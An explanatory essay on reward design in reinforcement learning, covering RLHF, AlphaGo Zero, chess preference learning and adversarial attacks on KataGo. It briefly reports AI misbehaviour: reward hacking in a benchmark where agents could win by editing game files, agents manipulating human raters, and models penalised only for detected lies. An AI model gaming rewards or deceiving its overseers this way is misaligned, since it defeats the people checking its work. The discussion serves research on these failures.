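# Reward design in reinforcement learning: when to program the reward and when to use human feedback

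## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The system shifts towards actions that earned higher rewards, without being shown the correct ones. Researchers have used RL to train programs that play board games, land helicopters, race simulated cars and answer questions in chat. In each case, someone has to decide what earns the reward. This decision is called reward design, and it largely determines what the system learns to do.

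People often believe both that defining the reward well is the main difficulty in reinforcement learning and that human ratings should supply the reward only where no better objective exists. The board game Go is the usual example of a task with a better objective, because a win is easy to define and hard to fake.

### A robot in a corridor

The standard vocabulary is that of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). As an example, a robot stands in a corridor three cells long, with an exit at the right-hand end. The robot is the *agent*. Its *state* is the cell it stands in, and its possible *actions* are a step left or a step right (a step into the end wall leaves it where it was). Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, such as "always step right". After each step, a *reward function* gives it a number, which in this example is 1 for leaving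 through the exit and 0 for anything else.

What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of its rewards over time. Usually later rewards count for less, and the formula for this discounted return is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where Rₜ₊₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.9 and start the robot in the left-hand cell. If it walks straight out, its rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If it first bumps into the wall twice, the 1 arrives on the fifth step and the return is 0.9⁴, about 0.66. Discounting makes speed worth something.

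If γ is 1, that difference disappears and both walks return exactly 1. Sutton and Barto use this mistake as an exercise. A designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot never gets better at escaping. The designer wanted a quick escape but rewarded every escape equally, however long it took. A common fix is to give a reward of −1 for every step, so that the direct walk returns −3 and the longer one returns −5.

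A *value function* gives the return to be expected from each state under a given policy. For "always step right" with γ = 0.9, the values of the three cells from left to right are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The robot has to estimate these numbers from experience. Sutton and Barto show one way of doing so with noughts and crosses, where a position's value is the estimated chance of winning from it. After a move, the program shifts the value of the earlier position S a fraction α of the way towards the value of the later position S′:

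V(S) ← V(S) + α[V(S′) − V(S)]

With α = 0.1, a position valued at 0.5 that leads to a won position (value 1) rises to 0.55. Over many games, the effect of the win spreads back to the opening moves. The reward in this example is trivial to write down, and all the ingenuity goes into estimating the values. Sutton and Barto say that the central role of value estimation is arguably the most important thing researchers have learned about reinforcement learning in six decades.

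### Where the reward comes from

Designers can write the reward function themselves, as code. This *programmed reward* is a single line for the corridor, but for a vehicle it may be a long formula that weighs speed against comfort and safety.

A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check of the result. A program compares an answer with the known one, runs software against its tests, or passes a proof to a proof checker. Such checks are also code, so the distinction from programmed rewards is not strict, and the rule that scores a finished game of Go could count as either. In practice, a check determines whether a result is right, while a hand-written formula for a good landing has to specify how much to penalize each bump.

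The remaining source of reward is *human feedback*. People look at two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one, and a neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict their picks. The network's output then serves as the reward. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write that RLHF differs from ordinary RL because a person in the loop defines the objective and keeps refining it, instead of an engineer fixing it in advance.

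Turning picks into numbers takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their predicted returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the returns that the reward model predicts for the two behaviours. If it predicts 3 for A and 1 for B, the difference is 2, so the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Equal returns give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become more probable. If raters keep choosing B over A, B's predicted return rises relative to A's and eventually exceeds it.

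The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result, so a score above zero doesn't mean that a behaviour is good in any absolute sense. The formula also treats every choice as a noisy reading of one common scale, so the fitting procedure can't distinguish two raters who disagree on principle from one rater who is sometimes careless.

### Who holds the two theses

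The first thesis, that defining the reward is the main difficulty, has support among RL researchers. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) calls the reward function arguably the most important knob a designer has. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), argues the point at more length and with more alarm. He describes the reward function as a tiny part of the source code with a massive influence on the outcome. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. If it receives +1 for a win at Reversi and −1 for a loss, it gets better and better at winning. If the signs are swapped, it gets better and better at losing.

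A flipped sign is easy to spot, but the mistake in Byrnes's other example is harder to see. A penalty for lying sounds like a good idea, but the reward function can respond only to the lies it detects, so in practice the penalty is the same as one for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad idea.

Byrnes supports the first thesis only with a qualification. Replying to readers, Byrnes says that a quite simple reward function would be enough to produce an AI far more capable than any human. But nobody knows how to write one that would make such a system care about people's welfare. Byrnes therefore sees the reward as the central problem for safety but hardly a problem for capability. Anyone who calls reward design "the hard part" should say whether they mean the hard part of making AI safe or of making it capable.

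Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives the clearest statement of the second thesis, that human feedback is a fallback. In the August post *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy (2024) argues that reinforcement learning is powerful but RLHF is not. Karpathy calls a reward model a "vibe check" because it gives high scores to the kind of answer raters tend to like. Those scores are a *proxy* for solving the user's problem, meaning a measure that stands in for the real aim but can diverge from it. Karpathy considers a second objection much more serious. A reward model is a huge neural network trained on a limited set of examples, and it gives some outputs outside that set high scores by accident. Reinforcement learning finds these outputs, so a chat assistant may begin to answer many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model rates that string as excellent. Developers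 can add such outputs to the reward model's training data, but others turn up, so they stop reinforcement learning after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Karpathy also imagines training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, on human opinions of board positions, and concludes that this would not produce interesting results.

The second thesis relies on both of these objections. The first objection is that what raters like may differ from what is true or useful. The second is about the network that imitates the raters, and it would apply even if the raters never made a mistake.

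Karpathy still thinks RLHF is worth doing, because judging an answer is easier than writing one. An average person would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could pick the best of several, and RLHF turns such choices into a training signal. Karpathy also sees no real objective available for much of what people ask of a chat assistant, such as summarizing a text, writing a joke or answering a slightly vague question about a failed software installation. In August 2024 Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown true RL on a language model in an open domain at scale. Within about a year, training on automatically checked mathematics and code had become a major stage in building such models, which fits the prediction that developers would move to real objectives where they could find them. However, Karpathy has since come to distrust reward functions in general, according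 to The Decoder's article *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning for LLM training*.

Kaufmann and colleagues view human feedback more favourably. They write that it is often closer to the true objective than a hand-specified reward is, and they ask what the right formula would be for a household robot or for a car in a busy city. They also note concerns that an agent may learn to manipulate the people who rate it or exploit their errors of judgement. They and Karpathy disagree because they compare human feedback with different things. Human feedback is a poor substitute for a win at Go, but it may well measure good housekeeping better than an engineer's guess at a formula, in which case it is wrong to call it a "fallback".

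### Is reward design neglected?

Byrnes also argues that RL researchers have put little effort into the choice of reward function. A 300-page RL textbook, Byrnes says, probably has about half a page on that choice, and the rest covers how to maximise whatever reward the designer has chosen. Byrnes thinks even David Silver and Richard Sutton, who want agents to learn from rewards measured in the world, have given the question only a cursory and flawed analysis.

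Sutton also co-wrote the field's best-known textbook, so the remark is easy to check. Section 17.4 of Sutton and Barto, "Designing Reward Signals", runs from page 469 to page 472. It takes up a little over three of the book's 480 pages before the references, or about 0.7%. Byrnes's half page in 300 would be about 0.17%. The joke understates the share by a factor of four, but the share is still small, even with the page or so on goals and rewards in chapter 3 and a passage on badly chosen rewards near the end. Sutton and Barto call the design of the reward signal a critical part of any application, yet they report that in practice it is often an informal search by trial and error: if the agent learns the wrong thing, the designer tweaks the reward and tries again.

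Other teaching material gives reward design more attention. The textbook *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a chapter called *Rewards*, which describes itself as short but ranks reward design among the field's fundamental problems. Hahsler, in *Reward Engineering*, builds a lecture on Sutton and Barto's section, and Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reward*, do much the same for students at Edinburgh. At Stanford, Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, opens his lecture notes with King Midas, whose wish was granted exactly as he stated it. Research also continues, and Ma, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had AI models search for reward functions for a racing game from written instructions alone.

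Byrnes would not deny any of this, and counts several existing lines of work as reward design, including extra rewards for curiosity and methods that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. Byrnes's remaining, narrower complaint is that hardly anyone is working on which reward would produce a powerful agent that cares about people. The page count is weak evidence for the first thesis in any case. Textbooks give the most space to topics with general methods to teach, and a problem can get few pages either because it is easy or because nobody knows what to write about it.

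### Three difficulties under one name

"Defining the reward is the main difficulty" runs together three things that can go wrong separately.

- **Specifying the aim.** The reward must rank better behaviour above worse. The undiscounted maze robot fails here, since its reward does not distinguish a quick escape from a slow one.
- **Finding behaviour that achieves the aim.** Suppose the way out of a maze takes twenty correct left-or-right choices in a row. A reward of 1 for escaping states the aim perfectly, yet a robot choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until it succeeds it has nothing to learn from. Sutton and Barto call this the problem of sparse reward, and point out that it is partly a problem with the agent's policy, which keeps the agent away from the states that would reward it.
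- **Getting the behaviour to hold in new situations.** Train the corridor robot with the exit always on the right, then move the exit to the left. A robot that has learned "go right" walks into the wall. Its reward was correct throughout, and it collected all of it.

In the last failure, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations. In the discussion of a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes grants that a designer would still face this problem even if they had somehow turned the desired motivation into flawless code and used that code as the reward.

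The first two difficulties are separate but interact, because designers can use the reward to address either. Sowerby and colleagues start from the fact that many reward functions share the same best behaviour, but some lead to faster learning than others. Sutton and Barto describe experiments in which an agent with limited time, computing power or information got closer to its designer's goal when the reward encoded a different goal. They compare this to taste. Animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved a liking for certain flavours, which worked well enough in the surroundings where it evolved but can do harm elsewhere. The most accurate statement of an aim is not always the best reward to learn from, so "defining the reward well" is an ambiguous instruction.

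Sutton and Barto nonetheless warn against using this freedom to add rewards for subgoals that seem to lead to the goal, because an agent may collect those rewards without ever reaching the goal itself. They prefer to leave the reward unchanged and give the agent a good initial guess at its value function.

### Ng's test

When a trained system behaves badly, its designers need to know whether to repair the reward or the learning algorithm. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a practical guide for engineers, describes a simple test, using the example of a helicopter learning to land with its engine off. The reward function R scores a whole flight. A crash might score −1,000, and a safe landing might score a positive number that depends on how smooth it was, how close it was to the intended spot, and how rough the ride down was. If the learned landings are plainly worse than a human pilot's,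 the designers use R to score one flight of each kind. If the pilot's flight scores higher, R ranks the two correctly, and the algorithm is at fault for failing to find the better flight. If the pilot's flight scores the same or lower, the reward is at fault.

In an invented example, a safe landing earns 100 points, minus 10 for each unit of bumpiness and minus 5 for each metre from the target. The pilot lands gently, with a bumpiness of 2, but misses the target by 4 metres. The learned policy lands hard, with a bumpiness of 6, but misses by only 1 metre.

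| Penalties | Pilot's score | Learned policy's score | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per unit of bumpiness, 5 per metre | 100 − 20 − 20 = 60 | 100 − 60 − 5 = 35 | the learning algorithm |
| 2 per unit of bumpiness, 10 per metre | 100 − 4 − 40 = 56 | 100 − 12 − 10 = 78 | the reward function |

The flights are identical in both rows. Under the second set of penalties, the algorithm succeeded in maximizing the reward, and more training would only make the landings more accurate, not gentler. One pair of flights is weak evidence, so engineers would repeat the comparison over many failures. In Ng's speech-recognition example, if the scoring function causes 95% of the errors, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of them.

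The pilot doesn't have to be perfect, but the flight must really be better than the learned one. Such a flight may be hard to find if the system already outperforms every human. A pass also shows only that the reward ranks those two flights correctly, and the reward may still rank others wrongly. Finally, "repair the algorithm" doesn't always mean leaving the reward alone. The twenty-turn maze would get that verdict because a successful escape scores higher than a failed one, yet the easiest fix might be a reward that has the same best behaviour but gives more frequent signals.

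The test cannot detect goal misgeneralisation unless someone runs it again in the new conditions. It also depends on a person comparing two landings and judging that the pilot's was better, because the reward function cannot supply that judgement. Ng's procedure therefore relies on the same kind of human comparison as RLHF, even when the reward is written entirely in code.

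## Go and chess: rewarding the win or learning from human judgement

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They compete to surround territory, and a player who completely encloses a group of enemy stones removes it from the board. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. To build AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict the moves of expert human players and then improved it by reinforcement learning. A separate network learned to predict the winner from a given position.

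The following year DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a successor that used no human games. People usually cite it as evidence of how far a program can get with a correct reward.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from wins and losses

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give a reward of +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it. The reward comes only at the end of a game, which can last up to 722 moves. They combine a neural network with a search so that the program can learn about every move from this single reward.

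The network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and a forecast v of the result. The forecast ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so it serves as the value function. DeepMind started the network with random weights, so both outputs were useless at first.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, improves on the network's first guess by looking ahead. It follows a line of possible moves until it reaches a position it has not examined before. It runs the network on that position and adds the forecast to a running average for every move along the line. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

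Q + k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average forecast so far, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The total counts the visits to all moves from that position, and k is a constant.

Suppose k is 1 and only two moves are legal. The search has tried move A 15 times, with P = 0.8 and an average forecast of 0.10, so A scores 0.10 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.30. It has tried move B once, with P = 0.2 and a forecast of 0, so B scores 0 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.40. Although A has the better average, the search tries B next because it has barely examined it. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search goes back to A.

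During training AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The share of visits that each move received forms a new set of move probabilities, π, and these usually favour much stronger moves than p does. The program chose its moves from π. After each game it stored every position together with its π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusted the network to reduce the loss

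l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² shrinks as the forecast approaches the actual result, and the sum shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The remaining term discourages large network weights θ. If the player won (z = 1) and the network had forecast 0.2, the first term is 0.64. If the search gave three moves 70%, 20% and 10% of its visits while the network gave them 30%, 50% and 20%, the sum is about 1.14. If the network matched the search exactly, the sum would fall to its minimum of about 0.80.

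The improved network guides the next round of search, which finds better moves, and the cycle repeats. The reward enters the loss directly only through the term (z − v)². AlphaGo Zero learned to choose moves from the search, which uses forecasts of winning to rank them.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the Lee Sedol version. By the standard Elo formula, a player that far behind wins about one game in 4,000.

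These results don't show how much human games had held AlphaGo back, because DeepMind had also changed the network and the search. AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version, helps separate the causes. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-made features, and it reached a rating of 4,858. Most of the improvement over the Lee Sedol version was therefore possible with human help. Removing that help seems to have added roughly another 330 points, and AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89 games out of 100.

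For comparison, Silver and colleagues also trained a second network with the same architecture on expert games from an online Go server. It predicted both human moves and the winners of professional games better than the self-taught network did. Yet the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, so agreement with experts was a poor guide to strength. Because the human-trained network learned by imitation and never received a reward based on human ratings, the comparison is direct evidence about copying human moves but only indirect evidence about learning from human judgements of them.

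DeepMind then generalised the method as AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Other researchers have since extended the approach to Hex and Gomoku, as Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*.

### Replacing the win with human opinion

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy imagines training a Go program on human preferences instead of rewarding it for winning. Labellers compare pairs of positions and pick the one they prefer, until there are perhaps 100,000 comparisons. A reward model fitted to those choices then provides the reward.

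Karpathy's two objections to reward models apply here. Labellers may misjudge a position, since one that looks good can still be lost. The learning program will also steer towards unfamiliar positions that the reward model happens to overrate.

AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, the best-known move in computer Go, illustrates the problem with relying on human impressions of a position. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, recounts that the move went against centuries of conventional wisdom. It explains that reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high return, with or without human precedent. A labeller in 2015 would probably have marked the resulting position down, and a reward model would have learned to do the same.

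AlphaGo Zero also contains a neural network that scores positions, and it too can give accidental high scores. If self-play reaches a position the network has overrated, the player who aimed for it loses, the game's result z is −1 for that player, and the next round of training lowers the network's score for the position. A reward model's mistakes are not corrected this way until somebody collects more human judgements. The win is useful to AlphaGo Zero because it is accurate and because a computer could determine the winner of 4.9 million games in three days.

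### Learning chess from annotated games

Chess players have published judgements of positions for decades, which makes a version of Karpathy's experiment possible. After an important game, a strong player, often a grandmaster, marks positions with standard symbols ranging from a decisive advantage for White, through equality, to a decisive advantage for Black. In *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014) turned these symbols into comparisons. Two positions from the same game yield a preference if one is marked as more favourable to White than the other. They never compared positions from different games, since one annotator's "decisive" advantage may be another's "moderate" one. From 86,767 annotated games in a commercial database, they derived 5.05 million preferences, about fifty times as many comparisons as Karpathy imagines.

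They used the preferences to retune Cuckoo, a strong open-source chess program. Like most chess programs of the time, Cuckoo searched ahead and scored the positions it reached with an *evaluation function*. Cuckoo's was a weighted sum of 16 features, such as the difference in material, the safety of the king and the placement of the rooks. Wirth and Fürnkranz kept the features and used a learning algorithm to find weights that scored the annotator's preferred position higher in as many pairs as possible. The retuned versions then played tournaments at two seconds a move.

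None of the learned functions matched the original, hand-tuned one. More data of the same kind would not have helped, since a tenth of the position preferences gave almost the same playing strength as all of them. The learned functions fell short because their weights undervalued the pieces themselves. Wirth and Fürnkranz suspected that annotators comment mainly on positions that are hard to assess. Annotators rarely write that being a queen down is bad, because every player knows it, so an algorithm that learns only from their notes may miss it.

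They tested this explanation by adding obvious positions to the data. For each position that an annotator had marked as decisive, they removed a random piece other than a pawn or king from the losing side to create an obviously worse position. This added 3.41 million preferences. The functions learned from the expanded data beat all the other learned ones but still fell short of the hand-tuned function. Adding positions in which a player had resigned brought no further gain. The lack of obvious positions therefore explains part of the weakness, but perhaps not all of it.

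Wirth and Fürnkranz's earlier study, *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, used only comparisons between moves. In its tournaments, the original Cuckoo had an Elo rating of 2,966, a version with random weights had 2,332, and the learned versions were rated well below the original. Yet the learned function agreed with the annotators almost as often as Cuckoo's own function did, 65.1% of the time compared with 66.2%. As with the human-trained Go network, agreement with experts was a poor guide to playing strength. More flexible, non-linear models agreed with the annotators up to 68.7% of the time, but only a linear function fitted easily into the chess program.

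That restriction limits what the experiment can show about Karpathy's case. A weighted sum of 16 sensible features can produce far fewer accidental high scores than a large neural network, and the experiment used no reinforcement learning that could have found them. It therefore barely tested the danger that Karpathy considers worse. The trouble also came from the choice of positions, and there is no sign that the annotators judged them badly. Someone collecting comparisons on purpose could show people lopsided positions too, or positions from the program's own games. On the other hand, the annotators were experts with as much time as they wanted, which favoured human judgement. Wirth and Fürnkranz conclude that annotations should be combined with other phases of learning, such as self-play.

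Learning from human choices had a more encouraging result in the board game Othello. In *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, Runarsson and Lucas (2014) took games from French competitions and treated each move played as preferable to the other legal moves. They compared this with temporal-difference learning, the kind of value estimation described earlier for noughts and crosses, which learned the expected result from the same games. The function that learned from human choices predicted moves better and won more games. This result came from a fixed set of games and a simple evaluation function. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, could play new games whenever it needed them.

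### The reward took one line

Go does not fit well with the thesis that defining the reward is the main difficulty. A reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss takes one line of code, and Go programmers had used much the same signal long before AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues mention an earlier program, RLGO, that learned from self-play to predict the winner and reached only a weak amateur level. The later improvement to superhuman play came from better search, better networks and more computing power.

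Measurements within the AlphaGo project lead to the same conclusion, since search and changes to the network made the program stronger with no improvement to the reward. Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's trained network had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,100 points below the full program. A newer type of network added over 600 points in one comparison, and merging the move and value networks added about another 600.

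Byrnes's example of the flipped sign, which a defender of the thesis can cite, shows how much depends on the reward, but not that the reward is hard to get right. In Go the reward was decisive but easy to get right, partly because people had long ago settled what counts as winning and the programmers could use that definition.

Even so, the programmers had to decide how to score the games. Human players usually stop when both consider the outcome clear, and they agree which stones are dead. Human scoring rules are not well defined if a game stops before the boundaries are settled, and a program that begins with random moves will often stop too early. DeepMind therefore scored the training games by the Tromp–Taylor rules, a formal version of Go scoring that needs no agreement between the players. Attackers later exploited the difference between the two ways of scoring.

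### Winning and winning by a large margin

A win earns a reward of +1 whether the margin is half a point or fifty points. Suppose that, near the end of a game, a cautious move gives a 95% chance of winning by 1 point and a 5% chance of losing by 10. An ambitious move gives a 70% chance of winning by 30 points and a 30% chance of losing by 10.

| Move | Expected reward for the win | Expected margin in points |
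|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Ambitious | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 21 − 3 = 18 |

A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the cautious move, while one that maximises the margin plays the ambitious move and loses six times as often. The cautious move is better in a tournament, where only the win counts. But once the result is no longer in doubt, almost every move has the same predicted chance of winning, so a program rewarded only for winning can give away points without losing any reward. Someone studying good endgame play would learn little from it, and in a handicap game the program may have no good basis for choosing between moves for a long time.

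KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019, mainly maximises its chance of winning when it searches for a move, but it adds a smaller term for the expected score, which levels off for large leads. Among moves that are about equally likely to win, it therefore tends to choose the one that gains more points. During training, KataGo also learns to predict which player will own each point of the board at the end. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), predictions of this kind are used only to speed up learning, not to choose moves. They let a network learn something even from a game it loses. They also give KataGo detailed information about territory without rewarding it for taking territory at the expense of winning, which is the kind of problem Sutton and Barto warn that rewards for subgoals can cause.

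Learning from the margin of victory can also work better than learning from the result, even when only the win matters. Runarsson and Lucas describe how Logistello, the strongest Othello program, learned the value of positions from the final difference in discs. It played significantly better than an earlier version that had learned from the probability of winning. A program that learns only from the result can't distinguish a narrow win from a crushing one, although the positions that led to them may have been very different.

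### Weak players that beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo plays well in any position by training programs solely to beat it. KataGo's correct reward and superhuman results suggest that it might, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and had a new program play against it repeatedly. The new program learned only from its own side of the games. It could predict KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, but it had no access to the network's weights. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

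Their first attack exploited the scoring rules. The attacking program secured one corner and left a few stray stones, which a human opponent would regard as dead, inside KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if the game were settled, and the attacker then passed too, ending the game. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules the stray stones cancelled KataGo's territory, and the attacker won 99.9% of the time. KataGo had trained under these same rules, so its reward had been correct. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still change the result, and the attack lost all 1,000 games.

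They repeated the training against this protected version and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

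The attacking program plays so badly that amateurs beat it. People can copy its method. A Go expert on the team studied the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have used the method to beat several other leading Go programs.

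KataGo earns +1 for a game in which it saves the ring and −1 for a game in which it loses the ring. The reward ranks the two correctly, so by Ng's test the learning is at fault. Unlike the corridor robot that had learned to go right, KataGo shows no sign of having learned some goal other than winning, but it badly misjudges a kind of position that it rarely met in training. Real results correct a forecast only if self-play produces the position, and two copies of one program misjudge it in the same way, so neither is led to steer the game there.

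The attacker had the same reward as KataGo, +1 for a win. KataGo became superhuman by playing against copies of itself. The attacker trained only against KataGo, so it learned to beat KataGo but loses to beginners. Rewarding wins doesn't specify which opponents a program should be able to beat. The designers decide that when they choose its training games.

### Defences and the position in 2026

In December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring was already forming. The original attack gradually stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against a protected version from May 2023, and it won 47% of games.

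Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences in more depth and found that new attackers could beat them all. The first defence was used in later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. In the second, KataGo and the attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. KataGo used a convolutional network, which works mainly by combining local patterns, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misread very large groups.

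| Program under attack | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, with defensive training | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more defensive training | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
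| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer program | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then forbids the recapture it needs. The defences made attacks take more computation, and more search often helped. *Beyond the Board*, the attackers' own summary of the work, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. After the arms race, one freshly trained attacker won 81% of games against a KataGo that examined 512 positions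 a move but only 4% at 4,096. Each defence worked well against the attacks used to train it but failed against a variation that a person would hardly notice.

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks as the sole cause and named self-play as a likely remaining candidate, because an opponent with identical habits discourages exploration. But the full-size Go networks of Ju and colleagues learned from a million human games instead of self-play, and a conventional one still lost 70.44% of games to the original attacker when play began with a ring already on the board. A network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost only 23.91%. So the rarity of such rings may matter more than whether the training games came from people or from a program. The mixed network faced only the old attacker, though, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues broke had also looked good against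 old attackers.

The weakness remained in 2025. According to a note from that year on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, neural networks for Go were still weaker than usual with very large groups and in races to capture. KataGo adopted transformers in 2026, and the analysis service AI Sensei, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports significantly stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is good evidence of better play in ordinary games but weak evidence of resistance to a purpose-built attack, since the transformer program of Tseng and colleagues was also vulnerable to such attacks.

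KataGo can also lose to a person who gets a head start and more time to think. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against it and then won the next two, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that Shin's plan in the second game was to shrink the open space early and protect his lead. This is sound handicap strategy and has little in common with the ring attack. The match shows that the best human player can hold a head start of that size against KataGo, but an even game would be much harder.

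These attackers all still had to win on the board. Karpathy calls the reward in a closed game like Go impossible to game, which is true of AlphaGo Zero because it could only place a stone or pass. An AI agent with access to a computer can do more. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for reward hacking, asks agents to win from favourable positions against KataGo or the chess program Stockfish, and gives them tools that can reach the game's files. An agent could win by editing those files instead of playing well. A judge therefore checks each agent's actions for file changes and requests for outside help with moves. A proof checker, which gives a reward in mathematics much like a win at Go, needs the same protection from the system it is checking.

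## Games played with people: when a correct reward is not enough

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They can share what they know only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all the blue cards in someone's hand. The team tries to build five coloured stacks in the right order and scores up to 25 points. A computer can calculate the score exactly, so the reward is as easy to program as a win at Go.

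Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained a dozen agents on this score by self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but 2.52 when paired with agents from separate training runs that used the same method and reward. Each agent had developed its own meanings for the hints. In one pair, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read it as "play your second card".

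### Why self-play works for Go but not for Hanabi

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A simple game of this kind shows why the opponent's habits matter so little. Two players choose left or right at the same time. Player A wins a point from player B if the choices match and loses a point to B if they differ. If A decides by tossing a coin, the choices match half the time whatever B does, so A breaks even on average.

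Suitable self-play algorithms converge to strategies with this kind of guarantee in any finite two-player zero-sum game, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Real programs can fall well short of this guarantee, as KataGo's losses show, but in principle they don't need information about how people play.

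In one cooperative game, two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. If both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, they pass smoothly and each earns 1 point. Otherwise they bump into each other and earn nothing.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

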